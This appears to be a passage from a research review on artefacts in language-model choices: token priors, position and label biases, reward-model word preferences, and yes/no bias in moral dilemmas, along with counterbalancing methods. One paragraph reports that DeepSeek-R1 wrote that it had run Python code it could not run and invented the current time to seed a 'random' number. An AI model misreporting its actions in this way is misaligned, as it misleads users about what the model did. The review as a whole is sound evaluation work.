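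A favourite that clearly arose in post-training isn't necessarily a decision. Parikh searched OLMo's fine-tuning data for "serendipity" and found it in 395 of 2.15 million examples. Some of these examples show a model using software tools, including an invented one that supplies random words. That tool returned "serendipity" 21 times, more often than any other word. The model could have learned from such examples that this kind of word follows a request for a random one. The search doesn't prove that these examples caused the habit. But a habit learned this way would be absent from the base model and would still be a token prior of the post-trained model, produced without weighing one word against another.

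When Parikh asked an earlier panel of 44 models for "an unusual fruit", they named 12 different fruits instead of 4, but 44% of the replies were "durian" and another 34% were "rambutan". The models responded to the meaning of the request by moving to a new favourite. They therefore did not favour one fruit whatever the question, but "durian" could still be just the most likely continuation of the new request.

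### Reasoning before a random pick

A model that reasons before picking a number may not be making a choice. Coronado-Blázquez (2025), in *Deterministic or probabilistic?*, asked six models for random numbers in seven languages, with three ranges and six temperatures. Each combination was run 100 times, giving 75,600 numbers. One of the models was a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before it answers. The most frequent numbers differed between models and between prompt languages.

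When asked for a number from 1 to 100, DeepSeek-R1 could reason for several minutes and consider up to about 40 candidates. In more than 60% of cases it proposed running a line of Python code, and it often wrote that it had done so, although it could not run code. In about 30% of cases it proposed using the current time or date. In one case it wrote that the time was 3:14:23, divided the 23 seconds by 5 and used the remainder, 3, as its random number. The model had made up the time, so the result still depended on a free pick.

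In about 60% of cases, the reasoning at some point turned to simply picking a number, often a well-known one such as 42 or 73. The final answer often differed from the number the reasoning seemed to settle on. The picks were still similar to those of the models that answered at once. Similarly, in Parikh's census, 22 of 25 models whose reasoning can be switched off picked more conventional words with reasoning on.

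Models also favour some characters when asked for random strings. In *Mutual Debiasing via Dual-Seed Comparison for Probabilistic Sampling in Large Language Models*, Guo, Lv and colleagues (2026) collected 1,000 strings from each of six models. They asked for 16 random characters per string, drawn from the 95 letters, digits and symbols on an English keyboard, including the space. None of the models came close to using the characters evenly, and Kimi-K2.5 used only 29 of the 95. When the researchers asked a seventh model, Qwen3.5-27B, to base random numbers on such strings, many of its strings began with the same eight characters, "K7mP9xQ2".

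The favourites in these strings included digits and the symbols # and @, which are much rarer in English text than the letter e, so general frequency would not predict them. The strings look more like passwords, so the models may instead have produced characters that are likely in text described as random.

Guo and colleagues propose a remedy for people who need a random result from such a model. The model writes two strings, shuffles each, and compares them character by character. It records a 1 if the first string's character comes later in the standard computer ordering of characters, and a 0 otherwise. If both characters come independently from the same distribution, then

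P(1) = [1 − P(the characters are the same)] / 2

It doesn't matter which characters the model favours, because it favours them in both strings. If it used 29 characters equally often, the characters from the two strings would match 3.4% of the time and the probability of a 1 would be 48.3%. The 16 ones and zeros form a binary number, which the model converts into a sample from the required distribution. This gave better samples than two alternatives in 24 of 25 tests. The reasoning is close to that of counterbalancing and has a similar weakness, because the model writes both strings in one reply and the second may depend on the first, just as the post-trained Llama models avoided numbers they had already used.

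### Names that were popular in 2020

Another way to study taste is to offer two items at a time and look for features that the winners share. Blumer, Kumar and colleagues (2026) did this in *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs* with numbers below 1,000, first names from the 2020 US census, and fictional city names generated by Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of the models tested. Each data set had about 200 items, arranged in 200 pairs. The researchers asked about every pair in both orders and with 50 wordings of the question, such as "Which of these two names do you prefer?", for 20,000 comparisons per data set.

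The test covered five models, including GPT-5 Mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. For each kind of popularity, the table shows how often the more popular name won across the five models. A result of 50% means that kind of popularity did not predict which name won.

| The name that was more common ... | Share of comparisons won |
|---|---|
| among babies born in 2020 | 65–75% |
| among babies born in 2000 | 62–71% |
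| among babies born in 1980 | 44–54% |
| among babies born in 1960 | 34–42% |
| in the whole population in 2020 | 45–52% |

The models therefore tended to pick names that are fashionable for babies, and a name's frequency among people of all ages predicted almost nothing. Frequency in text could still explain the picks, because the census counts people and a model learns from text. A name can be common in text because of one president or one character in a series of novels, and some names, such as Grace and Mark, are also ordinary words. The name's first token may be shared with other words, and the model's probability for it depends on the question. Text about choosing a name may mention names popular with new parents more often than names from their grandparents' generation, even if the older names are more common elsewhere. A preference for fashionable names would then give the same results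 as a high probability of those names in that context.

The choice of names also made it harder to detect an effect of overall frequency. All the names came from the 100 most common for each sex, so the test compared very common names with fairly common ones. Adding rare names would make any such effect easier to detect. A more direct test would measure each model's probability for every name after a neutral prompt, and check whether the model still favours the fashionable name when both names in a pair are equally probable.

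Blumer and colleagues also checked how easily such patterns arise by chance. They put the names in a random order of preference, let the higher-ranked name win every comparison, and calculated the same percentages. In one of three such orders, the more common name in the census won 59% of the time, which was statistically significant. A consistent ranking of 200 names will match some feature by chance. The 75% for babies born in 2020 is well beyond anything in the three random orders, and the preference appeared in all five models.

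The results for numbers are harder to reconcile with frequency. Small numbers are generally more common in text than large ones, but the larger number won 70% to 79% of the time. Round numbers are also common, but multiples of 5 won 40% to 51% of their comparisons with other numbers. Prime numbers won 60% to 73%. "Preferring" a number may draw on the same associations as picking one at random, where a round number seems a poor choice, but the study does not test this.

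Some of the regularities depended on the wording. One of the 50 questions asked which item the model would "put first", and the model usually chose the one that came first in the alphabet or on the number line, which is a sensible reading of the question and not a preference for early letters. Other wordings changed the results for no obvious reason, and in the data the researchers tested, the differences between wordings were larger than chance would produce. The order of the options also mattered, with Claude Haiku 4.5 picking the name listed first 82% of the time. A position bias this strong moves the averages over both orders closer to 50%, so this model's 65% rate of choosing names popular in 2020 may understate its preference for them.

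### Thirty pairs of ordinary words

*Arbitrary Choices Are Not Random* (Alonso, 2026), an independent, AI-assisted project, tested word frequency more directly, though on a small scale. It asked 42 models to pick one word from each of 30 pairs of ordinary words, such as "sweet" and "bitter". Each pair appeared in both orders, ten times per model and condition, at a temperature of 0.7. The models picked "sweet" over "bitter" 90.6% of the time and "smooth" over "rough" 88.3% of the time.

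Alonso compared these results with word frequencies in general text. Words with a bigger frequency advantage tended to win more often, but the correlation was weak (r = 0.235) and could easily be due to chance (p about 0.21). The more common word won in 19 of the 30 pairs, and 19 or more wins would happen about one time in ten if frequency had no effect. There were clear exceptions, such as "mellow", which beat the much more common "sharp" 70% of the time.

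Alonso concludes that this rules out the simplest explanation by word frequency. It does show that the more common word doesn't always win, but the correlation rests on only 30 pairs, despite the 42 models and 48,316 valid replies. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.14 to 0.55, which is consistent with either no effect or a fairly strong one. The pairs were also not matched for pleasantness, which may explain results such as the one for "sweet".

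The study has other weaknesses, most of which Alonso lists. The service that supplied the models could send requests for the same model to different hosts, and for some open models the share of first-listed answers varied by up to 8 percentage points between hosts. Two models had so many failures that they needed separate treatment. Position had a larger and clearer effect than frequency. In the plain version of the question, the models chose the first-listed word 67.5% of the time, averaged over both orders.

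### Reward models and common words

Frequency might also influence a model indirectly, through the rewards used in post-training. A reward model is a model that scores replies in place of human raters. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) used ten open reward models to score every token in each model's vocabulary, up to about 256,000 tokens, as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" They repeated this with "best" and "worst" in place of "greatest", and tested whether more common English words got higher scores.

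The models usually gave higher scores to common words. But pleasant words are more common than unpleasant ones, so the researchers repeated the analysis, adjusting for each word's emotional tone. The table shows how many of the ten models gave significantly higher scores to common words.

| Question | Before adjusting for tone | After adjusting for tone |
|---|---|---|
| Greatest thing ever | 8 | 5 |
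| Best thing ever | 10 | 2 |
| Worst thing ever | 7 | 8 |

Most of the apparent preference for common words disappeared for the "best thing". The result for the "worst thing" is the strongest evidence that frequency has a separate effect, because pleasantness should count against a word there. Christian and colleagues suggest that the effect comes from the base models on which developers build reward models. If so, frequency could count twice in the ideal trained model that Korbak and colleagues describe, because that model depends on both the starting model's probabilities and the reward.

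A model can favour common words on average and still rank a rare word at or near the top. The ten highest-scoring tokens of one reward model included versions of "sonder", an obscure word that a writer coined in 2012 for the realisation that strangers have lives as complex as one's own. This fits the census, in which frequency had a modest influence overall and "serendipity" still came first.

Christian and colleagues had also asked ordinary post-trained models the question and ranked the tokens by probability. Tokens such as "The" and "A" scored too high because they are likely to begin a sentence. A researcher who took the most probable token as the model's opinion could therefore mistake a common sentence opening for the model's choice of the greatest thing ever. Christian and colleagues note that a different prompt might have given better answers.

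### Drawing marbles from a bag

Lovering, Krumdick and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts*, studied picks for which the prompt specifies the right probabilities. In one task, someone draws a marble from a bag of 98 blue and 99 red marbles, and the model completes the sentence with the colour. The researchers argue that the model's probability for "red" should be just over 50%, but GPT-4o gave it 99.7%.

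None of the 12 post-trained models tested, all from 2024 or earlier, did as well as a simple rule that gives 70% to whichever colour has more marbles. Many tended to pick the more numerous colour nearly every time, and some favoured the colour listed first or second. The colours themselves also mattered. GPT-4o-mini usually picked the more numerous colour when "white" came first in the prompt, but when "white" came second, it tended to pick the other colour over white, whatever the numbers.

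It would be natural to blame the frequency of the colour words, but Lovering and colleagues found no significant effect of it. The frequency effect that they report concerns the numbers in the prompt. They counted how often each number appears in a large collection of text and defined the gap between two numbers as

frequency gap = log |count of first number − count of second number|

In the base models, larger gaps went with worse probabilities (correlations of 0.55 to 0.71 on the marble task). In the post-trained models, the correlations ranged from −0.61 to 0.57, and in many of these models larger gaps went with better probabilities.

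The researchers stress that these are only correlations, and the change of direction is a reason for caution. Because a number's frequency is related to its size, the pattern could arise without any effect of frequency. A model that always picks the more numerous colour is wrong by about 50 percentage points for 98 and 99 marbles but by only 15 for 17 and 99. A model that always splits its probability evenly is almost exactly right in the first case and wrong by 35 points in the second. If pairs with a large frequency gap also tend to be further apart in size, the first model's error will appear to fall as the frequency gap grows, and the second model's error will appear to rise. Comparing pairs with the same ratio but different frequencies would separate the two explanations.

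### How tokenisation can favour a first letter

A favoured initial letter can come from the way software splits words into tokens. Suppose a model picks Nora, Sam, Sarah or Sophie with a probability of 25% each. If each name is one token, lowering the temperature doesn't change these probabilities because they are equal.

Now suppose the tokeniser, the software that divides text into tokens, makes the first letter a separate token. To keep the four names equally likely, the model must give N a probability of 25% and S a probability of 75%, because three of the names begin with S. At a temperature of 1, each S name still gets a third of 75%, or 25%. At a temperature of 0.5, the sampler squares the probabilities of the two letters and rescales them, which gives 10% for N and 90% for S. Nora's chance falls from 25% to 10%, and each of the others rises to 30%. An observer would see a preference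 for S even though the model had no preference between the names.

Discarding unlikely tokens can have a similar effect. A letter that begins many names has the combined probability of those names, so it is likely to be kept, while a name that is a single token is kept only if its own probability is high enough.

An informal experiment with two small GPT-2-style models shows how large the effect can be. The experimenter trained both on the same web text but changed one model's tokeniser so that a "c" at the start of a word was always a separate token. With unaltered probabilities, the two models began similar shares of their words with "c". At a temperature of 0.8, with only the 200 most likely tokens allowed at each step, the ordinary model began about 4% of its words with "c" and the altered model 10%. The experiment used only one model of each kind, and the change to the tokeniser was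 far more drastic than anything in normal use.

Ordinary tokenisers give most common words and names a token of their own, so token splitting is unlikely to explain why models favour a name such as Sophie. It could matter more for rare names and invented ones, such as those of fictional cities, which tokenisers usually split into pieces. If a provider reveals the probabilities, a researcher can remove the effect by multiplying those of all the tokens in each name and comparing whole names. Otherwise, the researcher can sample at a temperature of 1 without discarding any tokens, but may be unable to confirm that a commercial model used these settings. When Parikh requested a temperature of 0, the replies from 47 of the 105 models varied about as much as before.

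## Yes and no in moral dilemmas

Moral dilemmas have no answer key either, but a researcher can reverse the question and check whether the decision stays the same. Someone who would leave a meeting to help a roommate should answer "yes" to "Do you leave?" and "no" to "Do you stay?" A model that answers "no" to both gives answers that imply opposite decisions.

### Models that answer "no" both ways

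*Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared models with people in four studies. In the first, 285 Americans and several models responded to 22 dilemmas. *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) lists the models as GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and the chat version of Llama 3.1. When a moral rule conflicted with a better overall outcome, the models endorsed inaction more often than people did, a tendency known as omission bias.

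If the question is "Do you act?", a model that favours inaction and a model that favours the word "no" give the same answer. The second study, with 474 people, therefore used logically equivalent versions of the dilemmas. The models still favoured inaction, but most also leaned toward "no" however the question was worded. People did not show this lean toward "no".

A third study, with 491 people, found the same two biases in everyday dilemmas adapted from Reddit. According to 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No*, the yes-no gap in this study averaged 4.6 percentage points for people and ranged from 9.8 to 33.7 points across the four models.

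The models' tendency to answer "no" does not determine every answer. 404 Media also describes dilemmas about helping others, such as whether to stay in a job that you hate but that helps many people. When the altruistic option meant changing nothing, the models chose it 99.25% of the time on average, and that choice is a "yes" if the question is "Do you stay?"

### What a single "no" can mean

Suppose a model reads a dilemma, then the question "Do you approve of this action? Answer yes or no", and outputs "no". It may disapprove of the action, or it may tend to reject whatever a question proposes, to output the word "no", or to pick the option printed last. If the question is changed to "Do you disapprove of this action?", the first explanation predicts "yes", but the other three still predict "no".

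Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that the way earlier studies of models' moral judgements presented their options had confounded the results. Changing only the labels, from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)", could alter models' responses, and they conclude that the earlier findings do not hold up.

In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, Huang (2026) set out to measure each explanation separately. The figures below come from the revised version of November 2026. The study tested ten models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families, in 23 configurations with different amounts of requested reasoning, on 20 dilemmas about subjects such as assisted suicide, an overcrowded lifeboat and the killing of a tyrant. Nearly all the dilemmas were taken word for word from Cheung and colleagues. Each of the roughly 1.35 million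 trials was a new conversation at a temperature of 1.

Some models refused to answer two dilemmas about a vet, so the main results use only the other 18. In each, one course of action has the better overall outcome and the other respects a moral rule. The questions ask about the first course, called "the action" below.

Huang changed three features of the question:

| Change | What it separates |
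|---|---|
| "Do you approve?" becomes "Do you oppose?" | The model's view of the action from its habits of answering |
| "Yes or no" becomes "no or yes" | The answer word from its place in the list |
| Letters or other labels replace "yes" and "no", and swap meanings | The affirmative verdict from the label that expresses it |

### From a pair of questions to two numbers

The approve and oppose versions of a question form a flip pair. Let p₊ be the share of answers that favour the action when "yes" favours it, and p₋ the share that favour the action when "no" favours it. Then

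z = p₊ + p₋ − 1

b = p₊ − p₋

The first number, z, is the model's stance, from −1 (always against the action) to 1 (always for it). The second, b, is the apparent yes-no bias, the share of "yes" answers minus the share of "no" answers over the pair. A model that favours the action 80% of the time under both wordings has z = 0.6 and b = 0. A model that always outputs "no" has p₊ = 0 and p₋ = 1, so z = 0 and b = −1.

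Asking each pair in both printed orders splits b into two terms:

b with "yes or no" = word + position

b with "no or yes" = word − position

The word term is the average of the two results, and the position term is half the difference between them. A positive position term indicates a bias toward the first option.

With reasoning off, most of Claude Sonnet 4.5's bias towards "no" came from the word rather than its position. In the usual order, with "no" last, b was −0.91, of which −0.70 came from the word and −0.21 from the position. The model therefore answered "no" about 95% of the time in that order. The two terms imply that b was about −0.49 in the other order, or roughly 75% "no".

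The word term still combines two things, because "no" is both a word and a negative verdict. For the third change in the table, Huang told the model to reply with "A" for yes or "B" for no, and swapped the letters' meanings in other versions. Crossing the letters' meanings with the verb and the printed order gives eight versions of each question. Averaging over all eight cancels out any pull toward a letter or a position. Huang calls the remaining difference between affirmative and negative answers verdict attachment. A positive value means the model tends to affirm both that it approves and that it opposes.

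The separation is imperfect because the prompt still defines the letters as "yes" and "no", so those words can influence the model even though it no longer outputs them.

### Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.6-Luna

Huang's results for two models with reasoning off look very different before and after this last step.

| Measure | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5.6-Luna |
|---|---|---|
| Apparent yes-no bias | −0.91 | −0.08 |
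| Word term | −0.70 | −0.03 |
| Position term | −0.21 | −0.05 |
| Verdict attachment with A and B | +0.04 | +0.42 |

On yes/no questions, Sonnet 4.5 appears heavily biased and Luna hardly at all. A balanced audit, which uses both verbs and both printed orders, would lead to the same conclusion, because it removes the position term and leaves −0.70 for Sonnet 4.5 and −0.03 for Luna.

A developer relying on that audit might choose Luna to judge actions by letter, with the letters' meanings and order counterbalanced. The coefficients for the lettered questions imply that Luna answered yes about 57% of the time when asked whether it approved of the action, and about 85% of the time when asked whether it opposed the action. A consistent respondent's two figures would add up to 100%. A developer who asked only about approval would report that Luna favoured the action in 57% of answers, while one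 who asked only about opposition would report 15%. For Sonnet 4.5, the same calculation gives 53% and 49%.

The audit therefore ranks the models in the wrong order for this use. Its ranking is still right for yes/no questions, where Sonnet 4.5's answers do depend more on the wording.

Luna's result also held with labels other than A and B. Its verdict attachment was +0.38 with the labels 1 and 2 and +0.39 with plus and minus signs. It was positive in all 15 combinations of five label pairs and three reasoning levels, ranging from +0.16 to +0.42. GPT-5.4-mini showed the same pattern more weakly, with an apparent bias of +0.01 and verdict attachment of +0.22.

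There is less evidence for Sonnet 4.5. It gave a usable answer to every version in only 42.6% of the planned sets of yes/no questions, and its result with the labels A and B comes from 11 of the 18 dilemmas. With the labels 1 and 2, which covered all 18, its verdict attachment was −0.13, a lean toward the negative verdict but still far smaller than its apparent bias.

It is unclear why Luna's verdict attachment disappears when the labels are "yes" and "no". If the effects were additive, a pull of about −0.45 toward the word "no" would have to cancel the +0.42. But when Huang tested labels that resemble real yes/no words, Luna's pull was opposite to that of the Claude models, which mostly lean toward "no". Luna may respond differently to lettered questions than to yes/no questions, in which case the two sets of effects cannot be added.

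### Another way to turn the question round

Cheung and colleagues reworded the whole question so that each version proposed a different course of action, whereas replacing "approve" with "oppose" changes only one word. Huang repeated the full set of questions in Cheung and colleagues' style for three models with reasoning off.

| Measure | One word changed | Whole question recast |
|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5, apparent bias | −0.74 | −0.94 |
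| Haiku 4.5, word term | −0.40 | −0.58 |
| Sonnet 4.5, apparent bias | −0.91 | −0.96 |
| Sonnet 4.5, word term | −0.70 | −0.85 |
| Luna, word term | −0.03 | −0.29 |
| Luna, verdict attachment (A and B) | +0.42 | +0.13 |

Luna's verdict attachment fell to between +0.07 and +0.13, depending on the labels, and none of these values was clearly different from zero. A pull toward "no" appeared instead. Chance variation is an unlikely explanation, because Luna's average stance hardly moved when Huang asked it identical questions again some days later. The +0.42 therefore applies to approve/oppose questions and is not a fixed trait of the model. An audit that uses only one style of question can still miss a bias that is large in another.

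Huang gives three reasons to doubt that Sonnet 4.5's bias toward "no" on approve/oppose questions is a sign of neutrality. Neutrality is a possible explanation because "approve" and "oppose" are not strict opposites, and a person with no view could honestly answer "no" to both. However, models almost always committed to a course of action when asked to decide in their own words. The bias toward "no" also fell sharply when arbitrary labels replaced the words. Finally, Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4-mini were both close to undecided on nearly all the dilemmas, but their word terms were −0.70 and −0.03, so being undecided does not by itself make a model keep answering "no".

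The second reason needs a qualification for Sonnet 4.5, which still favoured one of the letters A and B by about 0.40 and one of the numbers 1 and 2 by about 0.23. This is the label bias familiar from exams. It is weaker than the bias toward "no", but not negligible.

### Why a decided model can look unbiased

As with the investment portfolios, an answering habit matters most when the model has no strong view. Huang describes this with a logistic curve:

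p₊ = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ + m)/s))

p₋ = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − m)/s))

Here θ is the model's stance on a dilemma, on a scale from −1 to 1, m is the size of the pull, and s determines how sharply answers change with stance. A smaller s means a more decisive model.

To measure θ without a yes/no question, Huang asked for ratings, such as how morally acceptable the action is from 0 to 10. Huang varied the scale, the wording and the direction of the numbers, and asked about both the action and its alternative.

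As an invented example, take m = −0.3 and s = 0.3. On a dilemma where θ is 0, the model favours the action 27% of the time when that requires "yes" and 73% when it requires "no", so b is −0.46. If θ is 0.9, the figures are 88% and 98%, so b is only −0.10 even though the pull is the same.

Gemini 3 Flash showed almost no apparent bias, but it was close to undecided on only three of the 18 dilemmas. The fitted curves suggest a sizeable pull toward "no" and a smaller one toward the first option, both hidden by its strong preferences on the other dilemmas. A test with harder dilemmas might reveal these biases.

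Huang then used a fitted curve and the original 20 dilemmas to predict Haiku 4.5's average biases on ten new dilemmas, before decoding any of its binary answers. The word term was −0.49 (predicted −0.44), and the position term was −0.32 (predicted −0.37). Predictions for individual dilemmas were poor, with correlations of 0.20 and 0.39. For position, reusing the old average would have been more accurate than using the curve. These results modestly support the fitted model, but they come from a single configuration.

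Asking the same question many times does not remove the bias. In the ratings, repetition accounted for only about 10% of the variation between forms of a question in the median configuration, and the rest came from differences between the forms. A researcher who collects 100 answers to one wording gets a precise estimate of that wording's result, including its bias.

### What reasoning changes

Huang found that a request for reasoning often produced none. At the low setting, Sonnet 5 used no reasoning tokens in 99.1% of calls, Sonnet 4.6 in 96.5% and Luna in 60.5%. Sonnet 4.6 used a median of seven tokens even when it had a budget of 8,000. The "reasoning" and "no reasoning" conditions in a study can therefore be nearly identical, and readers can't tell unless the researcher reports how many tokens the model used.

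When models reasoned at length, the largest biases shrank. The apparent bias moved toward zero by 0.70 for Sonnet 4.5, 0.31 for Haiku 4.5 and 0.28 for Opus 5. At its maximum setting, Sonnet 4.6 used a median of 656 reasoning tokens. Its position term shrank from −0.13 to −0.02, but its word term showed no clear change.

The GPT models followed different patterns. GPT-5.4-mini's apparent bias rose from +0.01 with no reasoning to +0.19 at the low setting, then fell to +0.11 at the high setting. Luna's apparent bias stayed between −0.07 and −0.09 throughout, but its verdict attachment fell from +0.42 to +0.32 and then to +0.22. Someone who tracked only the apparent bias would conclude that reasoning made no difference to Luna.

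Reasoning also made some answers harder to classify automatically. At Sonnet 4.6's maximum setting, the strict rule for recognising "yes" and "no" rejected 2,400 of 6,912 answers. Almost all of these answers were clear, but the word was in bold type and followed by a full stop. The rule's success rate varied with the strength of the model's view, so the rejected answers were not a random sample. Huang reports that a more lenient rule leads to the same conclusions about direction.

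### Taking yes and no out of the answer

Since the answer format causes much of the trouble, Huang also tried removing it. The model stated in its own words the one course of action it would take, without using yes, no or a letter. A second model, the judge, then recorded which course the first model had chosen, or that it had not committed to either.

1. Huang collected 23,035 replies from 21 of the 23 configurations, using 12 wordings of the request.
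2. Judges from two model families read the replies separately. Both found a clear decision in 97.5% of them.
3. The two families gave the same classification for 99.3% of the replies that both had scored. All 159 disagreements were about whether the model had committed at all. In 22,471 replies where both judges found a decision, they never recorded opposite ones.

A judge that answers with labels could itself be biased towards a particular label or position. Huang therefore swapped the order of the judge's options in 2,257 comparisons and used neutral labels in another 1,123. Neither change reversed any decisions. Transcription is easier than judgement because the answer is already in the text.

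The decisions also matched the models' ratings. Huang correlated the stance in the free-text replies with the rated stance across dilemmas within each configuration, and the median correlation was 0.87. The correlation with z, the stance from the yes/no and lettered questions averaged over the flips, was also 0.87. Three different ways of asking therefore gave much the same ordering of the dilemmas.

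A correlation would not reveal a constant shift, however. If free text made a model somewhat more likely to favour the action in every dilemma, the order of the dilemmas would stay the same and the correlation could still be high. Agreement between judges shows that a reply is clear, not that it reflects a considered choice. The opening words of a free-text reply also come from a next-token distribution, and some courses of action may be easier to express in likely words than others.

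Classifications are less certain for replies near the boundary between a decision and a refusal to decide. Huang re-read 120 difficult replies without seeing the judges' classifications, and agreed with the two judge families 87.9% and 78.3% of the time on whether the model had made a decision. Huang is the study's only author, so no second person checked these readings. One of the judge families came from the same company as several of the models it judged.

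### Is "no" simply a likelier word?

A word term of −0.70 shows that Sonnet 4.5's answers followed the word "no" in these questions, but not why. "No" may have a high token prior after any yes/no question, or only after questions about risky or harmful acts. Post-training may also have taught the model to answer cautiously when asked to endorse something, and "no" is usually the cautious word. Only a high prior after any yes/no question would be a token-frequency confound in the strict sense used here, because the model would still favour "no" with the dilemma removed.

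Huang tested 13 pairs of labels, including numbers, symbols and the words for yes and no in four languages. Models generally favoured one label more strongly when the pair more closely resembled real yes/no words. This suggests that the words' meaning or usual role matters, not just how often a particular string of letters occurs in English. Huang did not measure the probabilities of "yes" and "no" in a neutral prompt for the ten main models, so the token prior remains unknown.

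The best evidence about the base distribution comes from the fourth study by Cheung and colleagues. As Dolan describes it, they compared three versions of Llama 3.1: the base model, the chat version, and Centaur, which was trained further on data from psychology experiments. The chat version had strong omission and yes-no biases, but the other two did not. This suggests that the pull toward "no" comes from post-training rather than the base distribution. Centaur's result also suggests that whether further training produces the bias depends on the kind of training.

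The comparison is not conclusive, because a base model whose answers depend little on the question, as was true of many in the survey research, may show no yes-no bias. The result also covers only one model family, from 2024. Repeating the test on newer open models before and after each stage of post-training, with a neutral prompt included, would show when the bias toward "no" appears and whether it depends on the question being a moral one.

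## Value choices: when swapping labels makes a fixed letter look neutral

A factorial design extends counterbalancing to every combination of the features a researcher varies. In *Prompt architecture induces methodological artifacts in large language models*, Brucks and Toubia (2025) used one to test GPT-4. Each prompt listed three sets of five items, such as countries, and asked which of the last two sets was closer to the first.

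The researchers varied five features with two settings each, which gave 32 versions of every question. The labels were letters (A, B, C) or symbols (#, %, *). The last two labels could swap places, and so could the last two sets. The question asked for the "closer" or the "farther" set, with or without an explanation. They drew the sets at random, so an unbiased model should have chosen each place and each label about half the time. Across 5,447 valid answers, GPT-4 chose the first option 63% of the time. In the lettered prompts, it chose B over C 74% of the time.

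The design varies label and place independently, so it can separate their effects. The published averages imply that GPT-4 chose B about 78% of the time when B came first and 71% when it came second. With symbols, it chose the label % about 78% of the time when it came first and only 31% when it came second. Place therefore mattered much more when the labels were symbols. A strong bias toward B could explain only part of this difference, by hiding some of the bias toward first place, as in the survey experiments. If the two biases added in log-odds, and the bias toward first place were as strong with letters as with symbols, GPT-4 would have chosen the first option about 67% of the time in the lettered prompts, but it did so only 54% of the time. The choice of labels seems to have changed the position bias itself, which is a problem for any correction that assumes the two are independent.

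Brucks and Toubia suggest that GPT-4 favoured B because it is a common token, since the bias shrank with less common labels. Their results for the other models don't fit this explanation well. Llama 3.1 favoured % over * as strongly as B over C (77% in both cases), and GPT-3 favoured % more strongly than B. They also didn't measure how common each label is. A frequency explanation depends on the difference in frequency between the two labels, even when both are rare.

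They recommend combining many prompts rather than looking for a neutral one. When they took the majority answer over all 32 versions, the overall preference for one set over the other disappeared (50.01%). A coin toss would also pass this test, as they point out, so they ran a version with single words, using a computed measure of word similarity as a rough answer key. They found that combining prompts also made GPT-4 more accurate. If 32 versions are too many, they recommend balancing at least the order and the labels.

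The study found a lean toward the option listed first and toward the label B. Columbia Business School's press release about it, *No Matter the Question, ChatGPT wants to be First* (2025), incorrectly describes a bias for "Option A". A was the label of the reference set, and the lettered options were B and C.

### A fixed letter that averages to 50%

With value dilemmas, a researcher can't check whether averaging has made the answers more accurate or only more even. *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* shows how averaging can go wrong. Won, Jang and Kim wrote 18 dilemmas that set two values against each other, such as candour and care, or competition and cooperation. They gave these to nine models in Korean and asked for a single-letter answer. For each model and dilemma, they collected 40 answers, 20 with the first value labelled A and 20 with it labelled B.

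They measured how firmly a model takes sides with an index called extremity:

extremity = average over the dilemmas of 2 × |P − 0.5|

P is the share of the 40 answers that choose the first value. The index is 1 if the model always chooses the same value within each dilemma, and 0 if it splits evenly on all of them. A researcher might read a low score as neutrality.

On a dilemma between fairness and aggregate benefit, Claude Opus 4.8 answered B 20 times out of 20 under both labellings. B stood for fairness in half of the trials and for aggregate benefit in the other half, so P was 0.50. The first row of the table shows this case, and the other two rows are invented for comparison.

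| Answers | Share choosing fairness | Extremity |
|---|---|---|
| B every time, under both labellings | 50% | 0 |
| 10 A's and 10 B's under each labelling | 50% | 0 |
| A 19 times out of 20 when A is fairness, B 18 times out of 20 when B is fairness | 92.5% | 0.85 |

The first two models get the same score, although one always writes B and the other varies its letter. Counting the letters easily distinguishes them, because a model that chose at random would write the same letter 40 times in a row about once in 550 billion attempts.

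The researchers call a dilemma position-locked if the model's majority letter is the same under both labellings, and report the share of locked dilemmas next to the extremity score. In their main data, DeepSeek V4 Flash had an extremity of 0.06 and was locked on all 18 dilemmas. It answered B 95% of the time. Opus 4.8 scored 0.34 with 11 locked, and Claude Sonnet 5 scored 0.48 with 9 locked. The other six models scored between 0.77 and 0.95, with at most 4 locked.

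Across the nine models, the correlation between extremity and the share of locked dilemmas is −0.986. Most of this correlation follows from the definitions, so it isn't strong evidence that locking causes apparent neutrality. A locked dilemma has a P near 0.5 and adds almost nothing to extremity, so a model's extremity can't be much higher than its share of unlocked dilemmas. For Opus 4.8, that share is 7/18, or 0.39, and its extremity is 0.34. The limit is only approximate, because a model can give the same majority letter under both labellings and still respond somewhat to content. Won and his co-authors therefore treat the correlation as a description and base their argument on what happened when they measured the models again.

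The low scores came mainly from the locked dilemmas, where the model kept the same letter when the labels were swapped. Opus 4.8's average extremity was 0.17 on its 11 locked dilemmas and 0.62 on the 7 where its letter changed with the labels. For Sonnet 5 the figures were 0.09 and 0.87.

### How much locking to expect by chance

A model with no preference for any letter or value will still have some dilemmas that count as locked. With 20 random answers, the chance of a majority for A is 0.412, the chance of a majority for B is the same, and the chance of a tie is 0.176. The chance of getting the same majority letter under both labellings is therefore

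2 × 0.412² = 0.339

or about 6 dilemmas out of 18. DeepSeek's 18 is far above this, and Opus 4.8's 11 would be unlikely by chance (p about 0.017). Sonnet 5's 9 could plausibly be chance (p about 0.12), so the researchers don't count it as an established case.

The researchers apply this standard less strictly to newer models. In a later test, Claude Opus 5 had 3 locked dilemmas and three other Claude models had 4 each, so the researchers conclude that the lock has not disappeared. But a model that is undecided on six dilemmas would show about two locks by chance, so three or four are weak evidence. The researchers suggest testing the letter counts on each dilemma separately, which would be more sensitive than a majority vote.

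Software that parses the replies can also create a lock. On a dilemma about pleasure and discipline, Claude Haiku 4.5 declined to choose or hedged in 26 of 40 replies, some of which said that it could not reduce the choice to A or B. The original program still extracted a letter from these sentences, so the dilemma counted as locked. It no longer counted as locked under a stricter rule that accepted only replies beginning with A or B.

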